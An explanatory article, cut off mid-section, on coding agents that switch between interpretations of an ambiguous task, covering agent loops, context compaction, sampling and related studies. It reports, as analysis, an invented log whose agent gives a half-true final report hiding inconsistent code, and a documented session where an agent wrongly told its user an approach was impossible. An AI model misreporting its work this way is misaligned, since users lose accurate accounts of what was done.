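# Oscillation between competing task interpretations in long-horizon coding agents

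## What it means for a coding agent to switch between interpretations

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading, editing or running code, and seeing its result. People give these agents tasks in ordinary language, and a task description often fits several incompatible behaviours of the code. The agent then has to adopt an interpretation, which is an account of what the task requires that is precise enough to settle which behaviour would satisfy it. Sometimes an agent oscillates between interpretations, meaning that it starts building on one, switches to another that conflicts with it, and later switches back, although it has learned nothing that would justify either switch.

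Nobody appears to have counted such returns directly. The evidence consists of one experiment that comes close and many studies of related behaviour. This makes a strict definition more important, because without one almost any untidy run looks like oscillation.

### How an agent works through a task

The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, runs the actions that the model requests and controls what text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the tools that the model may call, a description of the working directory, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command, or a message to the user. For a tool call, the harness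 executes it, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

According to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), most popular coding agents run on this loop. The paper presents the loop as an algorithm and works through a short session in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file. At the first call, the model requests the file's contents. At the second, with the contents now in its input, it writes that the issue is on line 42 and requests a patch. At the third, it requests a test run.

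The third call has access to what the second one found only through the text. The harness added the remark about line 42 to the input, and the patch changed the file. The model carries no other working memory between calls, so a decision survives only if it is in the context (the text the model receives) or reflected in the files. Bolin's January 2026 post described Codex as sending the whole history with every request. A newer connection type, which OpenAI documents in *WebSocket mode*, lets a harness send just the new items with a reference to the previous response. That reduces the overhead of each call, but the model still depends on the accumulated conversation. Without that conversation, a fresh session "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic's engineers put it in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*.

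The context has a maximum size, called the context window. When a run approaches that limit, the harness replaces older material with something shorter, a step known as compaction. In the session that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the test output is so large that the harness must compact immediately afterwards, and what it keeps determines whether the next call still includes the decision about the fix, the details of the failure or the user's original request. Files last longer than the context, but they usually hold a decision without the reasons for it. For example, code that skips a row does not record that the agent considered overwriting the row and decided not to.

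These weaknesses would matter little if agents only did short jobs. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks agents can do using the time horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length here means how long a human expert would take, so it indicates difficulty rather than the agent's running time; agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming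 harder to measure. METR designs its tasks to be well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so its measurements should not be applied to vague requests. Its description of a typical multi-hour task is still relevant: debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried".

### An ambiguous ticket

Suppose a ticket reads, "The importer creates duplicate customers. Fix it." The importer reads files of customer data into a database. If the database already holds Ana Ruiz with one phone number, and a new file contains a row for Ana Ruiz with a different number, the importer currently adds a second Ana Ruiz.

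Under interpretation A, the importer should skip an incoming row whose customer already exists, so Ana Ruiz keeps her old phone number. Under interpretation B, the importer should overwrite the existing record with the incoming row, so she gets the new one. Both interpretations fit the ticket, and either behavior stops the duplicates and passes a test that only counts customers. "Remove the duplication" is not yet an interpretation, because it doesn't specify which phone number the database should contain afterwards.

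The following invented log shows an agent that switches from interpretation A to B and back to A. The importer in the log has one function for CSV files and another for JSON files.

| Step | What the agent does (invented log) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the importer's source. Both functions insert every row without looking for an existing customer. | none yet |
| 2 | Reasons: "We already have this customer, so the row is redundant. Skip it." Edits the CSV function accordingly. | A |
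| 3 | Writes a test that imports Ana Ruiz twice from a CSV file and expects one record. The test passes. | A |
| 4 | Turns to the JSON function. Reasons: "A repeated row means the customer's details have changed. Update the record." Writes code that overwrites. | B |
| 5 | Changes the CSV function to overwrite as well. The test passes. | B |
| 6 | Rereads the CSV function. Reasons: "This replaces stored data. A repeated row should be skipped." Restores the skip there. | A |
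| 7 | Runs the test, which passes. Reports: "Fixed. The importer now skips customers that already exist." | A |

### Switches, returns and oscillation

A trajectory is the full record of one run, with steps numbered t = 1, 2, …, T. Let z(t) be the interpretation that guides the work at step t, undefined until the agent has adopted one. Two accounts of a task are different interpretations only if they require the code to behave differently on some input. A and B, for example, require different behaviour on the second row for Ana Ruiz.

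- A **switch** occurs at step t if z(t−1) and z(t) are both defined and z(t) ≠ z(t−1).
- A **return** is a switch at step t for which z(t) = z(s) at some earlier step s.
- Let N(t) contain the instructions and tool results that have arrived since the agent adopted z(t−1), leaving out whatever merely repeats earlier parts of the trajectory. A switch at t is **unexplained** if nothing in N(t) favours z(t) over z(t−1).
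- **Oscillation** occurs when an agent leaves an interpretation and later returns to it, and every switch from the departure to the return is unexplained.

In the invented log, the agent switches interpretations at step 4 and switches back at step 6. It sees a test pass before step 4 and again at step 5, but the test would pass under both A and B, so neither result favours one interpretation over the other. Both switches are therefore unexplained, and the run meets the definition.

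We exclude repeats from N(t), even when an agent rereads a file whose contents compaction has removed from its context. The text is new to the model's input, but it has already appeared in the run. If rereading counted as new evidence, an agent could lose a decision, open the same file, and decide the other way, and the switch would count as explained. The second decision may even be reasonable given what remains in the agent's context, but we deliberately assess the run as a whole because the user pays for the whole run and receives its result.

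A single unexplained switch is not enough to count as oscillation, because an agent can leave A without new evidence after rethinking and noticing a mistake, as good programmers often do. Returning to A on the same evidence is harder to justify. If the evidence favoured A, the agent was wrong to leave. If it favoured B, the agent was wrong to go back. If it favoured neither, the agent made two changes and gained nothing. The return may well be the right fix for an earlier error, but an observer can tell that the agent made an error somewhere without knowing which behaviour the user wanted.

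An observer applying the definition has to judge which interpretation guides a given step and whether a piece of evidence favours one interpretation over the other. Logs don't record the guiding interpretation, z(t), so the observer has to infer it from the edits and from whatever reasoning the model's developer makes visible.

### The closest documented case

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session close to this pattern, which they found among ordinary development sessions. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, in a harness called Pi, and a second model played the user. When the user copied text out of Pi with the mouse, it picked up stray line breaks and spaces. The user asked for an explanation, a normal Pi extension that made one case work, and a report on anything an extension could not do.

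The agent investigated and decided to intercept Pi's own copy function, so that text copied with an ordinary mouse selection would be clean. It recorded this decision only in its reasoning, which compaction removed before the agent had written any extension code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that there was nothing to intercept when copying with the mouse. The user objected, and in the next turn the agent found the original approach again.

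The agent left an approach and came back to it, but this is not oscillation by the definition above, because the return followed the user's objection, which is a new instruction. The departure was unexplained. Woolford and Suzuki describe it as "reconsideration without new reason", borrowing from a philosophical theory on which an intention is a commitment that one does not reopen without cause. Intercepting the copy function and building a workaround are also primarily two designs, and only partly two readings of the request. In repeated runs from the moment before compaction, Woolford and Suzuki measured whether the agent carried on with its chosen design. They did not measure changes of interpretation as such, or returns to an abandoned approach.

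One of those repeated runs does contain a change of interpretation in the strict sense. Before compaction, the agent had decided that the user's request allowed it to replace Pi's copy function. Afterward, it rediscovered that option but rejected it as "not a 'normal pi extension'", taking the user's wording to rule out any tampering with Pi's internals. Neither the code nor the request had changed. The agent never returned to its first reading in that run.

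The study also shows why z(t) should track the interpretation that guides the work and ignore passing doubts. With compaction switched off, Woolford and Suzuki ran the session forward fifteen times. In six of those runs, the agent voiced the same sort of doubt that had ended most of the unsuccessful runs, for instance that the interception would be fragile, but it built the interception in all fifteen. Scoring each doubt as a switch would have recorded many switches in runs that never changed course.

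### Behaviour that resembles oscillation

Nobody can establish oscillation from the edits alone, because the same edits can be justified if the agent finds new evidence between them. Suppose that at step 4 of the importer log, the agent also opens the project's documentation and finds that imported files always hold the latest contact details. It now has a reason to overwrite, so the move to B is a justified revision. If it then finds a note before step 6 that staff correct phone numbers by hand and that imports must leave them alone, the move back to A is justified too. Every edit in this version could be identical to those in the original log.

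The user may be the one who changes their mind. If the user asks after step 3 for existing records to be updated, then asks after step 5 for them to be left alone, an agent that switches from A to B and back to A is following instructions. As much work is discarded as when the agent switches on its own, but the remedy lies with the user.

In goal drift, the agent moves away from its starting point and doesn't return. A drifting agent might first skip repeated rows, then treat similar names as repeats, then merge old records that no import had touched, and finally build a general clean-up tool for the database. Each step is small, but the final work has little to do with the ticket, and returning to the first interpretation would be an improvement.

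An agent can also keep one interpretation throughout and still be wrong. Suppose the repository already contains a failing test that imports Ana Ruiz with a new phone number and checks that the new number is in the database. An agent that skips the row, sees this test fail and dismisses it as outdated has kept the wrong interpretation throughout. This is lock-in, and it matters alongside oscillation because anything that makes an agent keep its first decision also makes it keep a bad one.

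Other runs repeat or reverse steps without any change in interpretation. An agent that runs the tests five times with the same mistyped path has not changed its idea of what the importer should do. Neither has an agent that first implements the skip by looking up each customer before inserting a row, then replaces the lookup with a database rule that discards any second row for the same customer, and then restores the lookup. Every version treats the second row for Ana Ruiz in the same way. Counts of reversed edits therefore include indecision about implementation as well as indecision about the task.

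A last related problem arises when an agent works on more than one task. *Switch-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tests whether an agent can resume an unfinished task after working on other unfinished tasks. It compares matched sessions of each task with and without the interruption. In all seven configurations tested, interruption lowered the share of tasks completed and raised the cost. In the trajectories, agents repeatedly confused the requirements of one task with those of another and lost track of their progress. Such confusion could cause an unexplained switch between interpretations. For example, an agent might pause the importer ticket, work on a price list where new entries must replace old ones, and then return to the importer and overwrite customers. But *Switch-SWE* measures completion, and an agent can fail to complete a resumed task without changing its interpretation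 of it.

### What a switch costs

Switching between interpretations discards work. In the invented log, step 5 replaces the CSV code from step 2, and step 6 throws away the CSV code from step 5. This hardly matters for a few lines, but in a long run each additional call also takes the accumulated context as input. At the prices Tirmazi and colleagues give for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a single call on a history of 800,000 tokens costs $8 for the input alone, before any discount for cached text. The harm also depends on when the agent switches. Switching before the first edit wastes some reasoning, but if the agent has already run the overwriting importer on a live database, restoring the old code does not bring back the phone numbers the importer destroyed.

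Mixed code is a worse problem because it remains after the run ends. At step 6 the agent restored the skip in the CSV function but left the JSON function as it was, so the finished importer skips existing customers in one format and overwrites them in the other. This behaviour is wrong under either interpretation. If the agent had kept to B when the user wanted A, the importer would at least have behaved consistently, and someone could have noticed the mistake and corrected it in one place.

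The final report makes the mixture of interpretations hard to find. Bolin notes that each turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, though the main output is often the code itself. Nothing in the loop forces the two to agree. The agent in the log reports that the importer skips existing customers because it holds interpretation A when it writes the message. The message is half true and the only new test passes, so the user closes the ticket, and the next JSON file overwrites Ana Ruiz's phone number. Something similar happened in Woolford and Suzuki's real session, where the agent reported that an approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

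## Ambiguous tasks, random sampling and the choice of an interpretation

The importer ticket fits two interpretations, but this ambiguity can make an agent switch between them only if two conditions hold. First, the model must be divided over the task, meaning that repeated attempts from the same text sometimes produce interpretation A and sometimes B. Second, the agent must decide what the task means more than once in the same run, since an agent that decides only once may decide wrongly but cannot switch. Researchers have measured how divided models are in several ways, but they have hardly measured repeated decisions within a run.

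### How one text can lead to different interpretations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If token i has score s(i), its probability is

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. At T = 0 the software simply takes that token.

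Suppose the agent has read the importer's code and written "A repeated row is probably", and that at T = 1 the model gives "redundant" an 80% probability of being the next word and "newer" 20%. In one run out of five, the model samples "newer". It then explains why the record needs updating and writes code that overwrites the record, although the ticket and the source code were the same in every run. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1, but "newer" still comes up in about 6% of runs.

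Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how early runs on the same task diverge. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that uses tests to check each agent's patch, with three open-weight models and two harnesses. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Some randomness remains at temperature 0 because rounding and the way a server batches requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

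In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make Django's Paginator class iterable. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file it assumed was the right one, inserted the new method in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

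However, both runs interpreted the task the same way. A chance difference in wording changed the approach and the result, so different results are weak evidence of different interpretations. The example also suggests why sampling makes runs differ from each other early, while each run then tends to stay consistent with itself. Every later token depends on the text already written, so a model that has just written that a repeated row is redundant will usually go on to write code that skips it.

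### Whether models spread over interpretations or settle on one

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, found that a model's answers disagree more with one another when the task description is ambiguous. They built Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 small Python tasks with four ambiguous rewordings of each. One task, much like the importer ticket, asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the function could return [1, 3, 5], dropping every number that occurs more than once, or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], keeping one copy of each.

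For each description, Yang and colleagues had a model write five programs and measured the share of pairs whose test results differed. On tasks from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, ambiguity raised this share from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the disagreement must come from ordinary bugs, since 14% of GPT-4's pairs differed even when the description was clear. The models are also old, released between March 2023 and January 2025.

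The average also doesn't show how the split varies across tasks. If each task had exactly two readings, a conflict rate of 28% could mean that GPT-4 leaned about 83 to 17 on every task, or that it split evenly on a little over half the tasks and was unanimous on the rest. On the unanimous tasks, an agent could decide again any number of times without switching.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) analyse each task separately and treat an interpretation as a pattern of behaviour, much as the definition of z(t) does. They sample programs from the model one at a time, run each on a set of test inputs, and group together programs that return the same output for every input. They stop sampling as soon as a second group appears, since this shows that the model is divided, or after k samples (ten by default). If all k programs fall into a single group,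 they say that the model has collapsed onto one interpretation. They call the collapse benign if the shared behaviour is the intended one and detrimental otherwise.

They applied the procedure to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. On the original task descriptions, which most researchers regard as well specified, detrimental collapse affected over 3% of tasks in HumanEval, over 10% in MBPP (378 beginner-level Python problems) and up to 32% in LiveCodeBench (182 recent competition problems). In one MBPP task, the function must return the maximum value of a list that mixes integers, decimals and strings. The benchmark's tests require the largest integer, but all ten of Claude Sonnet 4.5's functions returned the largest number, so a user reading them would have seen no sign of the other interpretation.

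Deliberately introduced ambiguity made such collapse more common. Richter and Papadakis used versions of MBPP whose descriptions had been rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory in an earlier study co-authored by Papadakis. With ten samples, the models still produced only one behaviour on 50% to 73% of these tasks. On 23% to 55% it was the wrong behaviour, up to 5.5 times the rate for the original descriptions. "Wrong" here means different from what the original benchmark required, and another reading of an ambiguous task may be reasonable. These figures therefore measure mismatches with the user's intention rather than failures of reasoning, although a mismatch is still a problem for a user who wanted something else.

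Yang and colleagues' result still holds, since Richter and Papadakis also found that underspecification increased disagreement on average, by a factor of 2.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's samples disagree on some ambiguous tasks, but on many others they all follow the same interpretation, often one the user did not intend. When the samples all agree, an agent's likely failure on the task is lock-in.

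The LiveCodeBench figure is the least useful of the three for this purpose. Making those descriptions less complete changed the rate of detrimental collapse by a factor of only 0.92 to 1.00. Competition problems are hard, so ten programs can share a wrong answer because the model cannot find the right method. Misreading is a more plausible explanation for MBPP, where the problems are easier and the rewording had a large effect.

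A more serious qualification concerns the number of samples. Richter and Papadakis give the number k of identical samples needed to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that any other behaviour has a probability of at most ε:

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉.

With k = 10 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives an ε of about 26%. Ten identical programs therefore do not rule out a model that would choose the other reading one time in five. Getting ε below 1% takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for a single pass through MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their experiments, Qwen3-32B produced a single behaviour on 73% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks with ten samples, but on only 24% with twenty-five. Many of the models that appear to have settled on one reading only favour it and would sometimes choose the other. That small probability matters more for an agent that decides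 many times than for a program that writes one function.

Raising the temperature did not help much. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, detrimental collapse fell from 15.1% at a temperature of 0.2 to 10.3% at 1.0. Richter and Papadakis also simulated a method that asks the user a question only when the sampled programs disagree. It raised GPT-4.1-mini's success on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36% to 51%. Across all the underspecified benchmarks, though, the method gave wrong solutions to between 11% and 50% of tasks without asking a question, because the sampled programs agreed.

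In these experiments, a model writes a single function in one go. An agent first gathers evidence from a repository, which might resolve the ambiguity or give its runs more to disagree about. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For almost every task, either all five of a model's runs succeeded or all five failed. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and every patch failed. The same happened on 7 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 33 with Llama 4 Maverick.

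Mehta attributes most of these failures to the agent repeating a single misinterpretation, and notes that the five failed patches resembled each other. GPT-5's averaged 0.85 on a standard measure of semantic similarity, against 0.53 for unrelated patches. This comparison is limited evidence of a shared misinterpretation because the unrelated patches came from different tasks, and two attempts at the same bug will look more alike than patches for two different bugs, however each attempt interpreted the task. The pattern of successes and failures is consistent with a repeated misinterpretation, but Mehta did not establish for each task that the runs shared one.

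Agents that answer questions by searching documents also repeat their mistakes from run to run. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found that 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where its runs followed nearly the same steps to a wrong answer. The figure for the older Llama 3.1 70B was 25%. How firmly an agent settles on one approach evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

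In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for longer tasks and ran agents on each incomplete version several times. They produced 233 such versions of office tasks set in a simulated software company. Agents failed every trial on 146 of them, got varying results on 54 and reliably inferred the missing information on 15. In the other 18, the removal had created a new task. Outcomes therefore differed between trials in fewer than a quarter of the cases. But agents can fail every trial in different ways, so the 146 uniform failures may well include tasks that agents interpreted differently in different trials.

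### Variation between runs is not switching within a run

The most detailed account of how agents' results vary comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time, and separated the two with a standard decomposition from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

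Bias measures how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance (Variance / Error). It is 0 if every failure is the same and 1 if the results vary but their average is correct.

To apply this to coding, they ran agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, 30 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each run produced a list of zeros and ones recording which of the task's tests passed. Let y(r,j) be 1 if test j passed in run r and 0 otherwise, and let ȳ(j) be the fraction of runs in which test j passed. For a task with R runs and J tests,

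(1/RJ) Σ (1 − y(r,j))² = (1/J) Σ (1 − ȳ(j))² + (1/RJ) Σ (y(r,j) − ȳ(j))².

The left side is the share of test results that were failures. The two terms on the right are Bias² and Variance.

If an agent passes a task's only test in 24 of 30 runs, ȳ is 0.8 and the error is 0.2, made up of a Bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Variance therefore accounts for 80% of the error. If the agent fails all 30 runs, the error is 1 and all of it is bias. The error would also be all bias for an agent that overwrites customers in every run when the user wanted to skip them.

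Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on tasks where agents took more actions on average. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task, split at the median number of actions. The longer runs again had higher error-incoherence, although average scores in the two halves were similar. This comparison removes differences between tasks, but the researchers observed run length rather than assigning it. A long run may make an agent erratic, or something going wrong early may lead the agent to take more actions. They did not investigate the mechanism, but they did count how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning about multiple-choice questions, as a rough sign of backtracking. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on one set of questions and a positive one on another.

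The models in these experiments were current in summer 2025. Newer models' results still vary between runs, by amounts that depend heavily on the model and the measure. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested agents on building and modifying web applications. Over three complete runs, the overall grade had a standard deviation of only 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5, against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. An average can stay steady even when results on many individual tasks change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model, M2.7, attempted them twice at temperature 0. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the mid-range model GLM-5.1 on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, so the nearly all-or-nothing pattern in Mehta's 50 tasks is not universal.

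These figures compare how separate runs end, so they don't measure switching, which happens within a single run. An agent that picks an interpretation of the importer ticket at random when it starts and keeps it to the end would never switch, but its results would vary between runs. If an agent instead reproduced the invented log every time, going from A to B and back to A, it would switch twice in every run and its results would not vary.

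Runs can also vary without differing in how they interpret the task. The two Django runs agreed on the task but put the code in different places. Much of the variation is also harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that call software tools, repeated runs mostly used the same tools in the same order. The arguments they passed to those tools differed considerably, but these differences had no significant relation to success.

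### What repeated decisions would do: an illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a split between interpretations combines with repeated decisions. Nobody has fitted it to real agents. Suppose a task has two interpretations, A and B, and an agent decides what the task means n times during a run. Each time, it picks A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, independently of its earlier choices. No new evidence arrives, so every switch is unexplained.

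Two consecutive decisions differ if the agent picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each of these has probability p(1 − p). A run with n decisions has n − 1 consecutive pairs, so the expected number of switches is

2p(1 − p)(n − 1).

With p = 0.8 and n = 6, this comes to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.6.

With only two interpretations, a second switch always takes the agent back to its first one, so the agent oscillates unless it switches once or not at all. It makes the same choice all six times with a probability of 0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶, or about 26%, and switches exactly once with a probability of about 17%. An agent that favours A by four to one would therefore still oscillate in about 56% of its runs.

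Real agents do not usually start afresh at each decision, because their earlier reasoning and code are still in front of them. To represent this, suppose that at each decision after the first the agent keeps its previous choice with probability r, and draws again as before with probability 1 − r. A switch now requires a fresh draw, so the expected number of switches falls to

2p(1 − p)(n − 1)(1 − r).

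| p (leaning towards A) | n (decisions) | r (keeps previous choice) | Expected switches | Chance of a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 6 | 0 | 0.48 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 1.6 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.4% |

The expected number of switches is zero if the model always chooses the same interpretation (p = 1), if the agent decides only once (n = 1), or if it always keeps its earlier choice (r = 1). Ambiguity affects only p, so even when the model's interpretations vary widely, the agent cannot oscillate unless something makes it decide again.

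The row with p = 0.95 describes a model that would produce ten identical programs about 60% of the time, in which case Richter and Papadakis's procedure would report a collapse. Yet an agent with the same leaning that chose afresh six times would return to an abandoned interpretation in 18% of its runs. Agreement among ten samples is therefore good evidence that a single decision will favor the usual interpretation, but much weaker evidence that an agent will keep to it throughout a long run.

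Keeping the previous choice reduces returns more than it reduces switches. Raising r from 0 to 0.9 divides the expected number of switches by ten, but it divides the chance of a return by about forty, from 56% to 1.4%, because a return takes two switches. Even moderately reliable records of earlier decisions might therefore prevent most oscillation while leaving a fair number of single unexplained switches.

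The calculation also shows that, for a given p, how often the agent switches does not affect how much final interpretations vary between runs. The agent's last decision is A with probability p for any value of r, because a new draw gives A with probability p and a choice it keeps was also A with probability p. If p = 0.8, two separate runs will therefore end on different interpretations 32% of the time, whether the agent reconsiders constantly or never. A researcher who looks only at final interpretations can estimate p from many runs, but not r. Repeated decisions of this kind also do not explain why Hägele and colleagues found more variation in longer runs, since the final choice is no more variable after six decisions than after one. Something else must add variation, perhaps errors that accumulate or the mixed code that switches leave behind.

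This scheme keeps the probability p fixed, but in real tasks p can vary from one decision to the next, which could raise or lower the number of switches. An agent that has already made the CSV function skip repeated rows will see that code when it gets to the JSON function, which should make A more likely the second time. But an agent that rereads its own overwriting code may notice the danger to stored data and become more likely to switch.

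The largest unknown is how often an agent chooses an interpretation again. In Woolford and Suzuki's runs without compaction, the agent always kept to its chosen design, which fits an r close to 1 as long as the decision stays in the context. If compaction removes the decision but keeps the ambiguous request, the agent has to choose again.

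## How truncation and summarization make an agent lose a decision

When an agent has to choose again after compaction, whether it makes the same choice depends on what remains of its earlier work. Harnesses differ a good deal in what they keep.

### When compaction happens and what replaces the history

Codex's source code is public, and in the version that Tirmazi and colleagues examined, the harness has a token threshold for each model, somewhat below the context window. When the conversation crosses the threshold, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed instruction to write a summary. The summary then replaces the conversation in every later call, and Codex shows a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction can reduce accuracy.

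Compaction usually happens while the agent is partway through a request, and the user seldom chooses when. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* analyzes 8,058 sessions and counts as a compaction any drop of at least 64,000 tokens from near the session's peak that the context does not quickly regain. A tool result came immediately before 67% of the compactions with Claude and 82.5% of those with Codex. At least one compaction occurred in 4.4% of Claude sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions. Those sessions averaged 2.28 compactions with Claude and 4.16 with Codex, and the 1% of those Codex sessions with the most compactions had 37 or more. A session can contain several requests, so these averages are not counts per task.

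According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code then rebuilds the context by reloading its system prompt, the project's main instruction file and its saved memory notes from disk. It also rereads up to five of the files that the agent had read or edited, starting with the most recently modified, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. Instruction files in subfolders are summarized with the rest of the context, and Claude Code reloads them when the agent next touches a file they apply to.

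Suppose compaction comes after step 3 of the importer log, when the agent has made the CSV function skip repeated rows but has not started on the JSON function. If the source file is short, the new code returns to the context word for word. The agent's reason for the change, that a repeated row is redundant, returns only if the summary includes it. A summary such as "Duplicates fixed for CSV, test passes, JSON still to do" would be accurate and look complete, but it would omit that reason, and the agent could decide again what a repeated row means in a JSON file.

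### Truncation, masking and summaries

Truncation deletes the oldest turns. Masking deletes old tool outputs but keeps the agent's words and tool calls. In summarization, a model rewrites the older material as a shorter text. *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, lists all three as options, and some harnesses combine them. Claude Code, for instance, first shortens large tool outputs and summarizes only if that does not free enough space.

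*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) defines masking as replacing the output of every action taken more than M turns ago with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", while keeping all of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source harness, so masking removes most of the text. Masking only slows the growth of the context, whereas summarization keeps the context within a fixed size because each new summary absorbs the turns before it.

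For the importer agent's thought that a repeated row is redundant, the three methods work out as follows.

| Method | What stays in the context | What happens to the thought |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The task and the most recent turns | It disappears once its turn is old enough. |
| Masking | The task, the agent's words and actions, and recent outputs | It stays, provided the harness keeps the agent's reasoning. |
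| Model-written summary | The task, a new text and a few recent turns | It survives if the summarizing model includes it, perhaps in other words. |

The proviso about reasoning matters because many hosted models hide their reasoning or show only a summary of it, as Woolford and Suzuki point out, and Claude Code does not keep it in readable form. If an agent edits a file without stating the decision behind the edit, masking preserves the edit but loses the decision.

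Lindenbauer and colleagues ran five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified and found that neither masking nor summarization consistently solved more tasks than the other. Each cut the cost per task by about half or more in most configurations. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of tasks with masking, 53.8% with summaries and 53.4% with its full history. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a small thinking budget, solved 36.4% with masking, 31.4% with summaries and 40.4% with its full history. These were mid-2025 models on fairly short tasks, where an agent that forgets a decision can often make it again from the issue text with little extra work.

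Summaries tended to make runs longer. Without the thinking allowance, Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. For Qwen3-Coder 480B, summaries lengthened runs by 13% compared with masking and 15% compared with the full history. Qwen3-32B went the other way, with masking lengthening runs by 13% compared with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. An agent that kept reopening settled questions would also need more turns, but they did not look for this in the runs, and turn counts alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

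### Writing a summary before knowing its use

A summarizing model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. After step 3, the importer agent might need its reason for skipping rows, the path of the test file, or the exact wording of an error message. Harnesses usually store the full history on disk, but most then send only the compacted version to the model.

Tirmazi and colleagues model this situation as a game. A condenser receives the history X and writes a message of at most B bits. A question q arrives only after the message is written, and an interpreter must answer it using only the message and q. In practice, the condenser is the call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

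They prove that this game is equivalent to one-way communication, a standard problem in theoretical computer science. Alice knows X and sends Bob a single message. Bob knows q and must answer without writing back. The proof is short, because the two problems consist of the same pair of functions: Alice's rule for writing the message is a condenser, and Bob's rule for answering is an interpreter. Any summarizer therefore gives a communication protocol with the same error, and the reverse also holds. If R(ε) is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an error of at most ε, then

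smallest sufficient summary = R(ε).

Computer scientists have worked out R(ε) for many kinds of question, so those results apply here. The equality covers a single compaction. A second compaction of the first one's output cannot recover what the first lost, and it may lose more.

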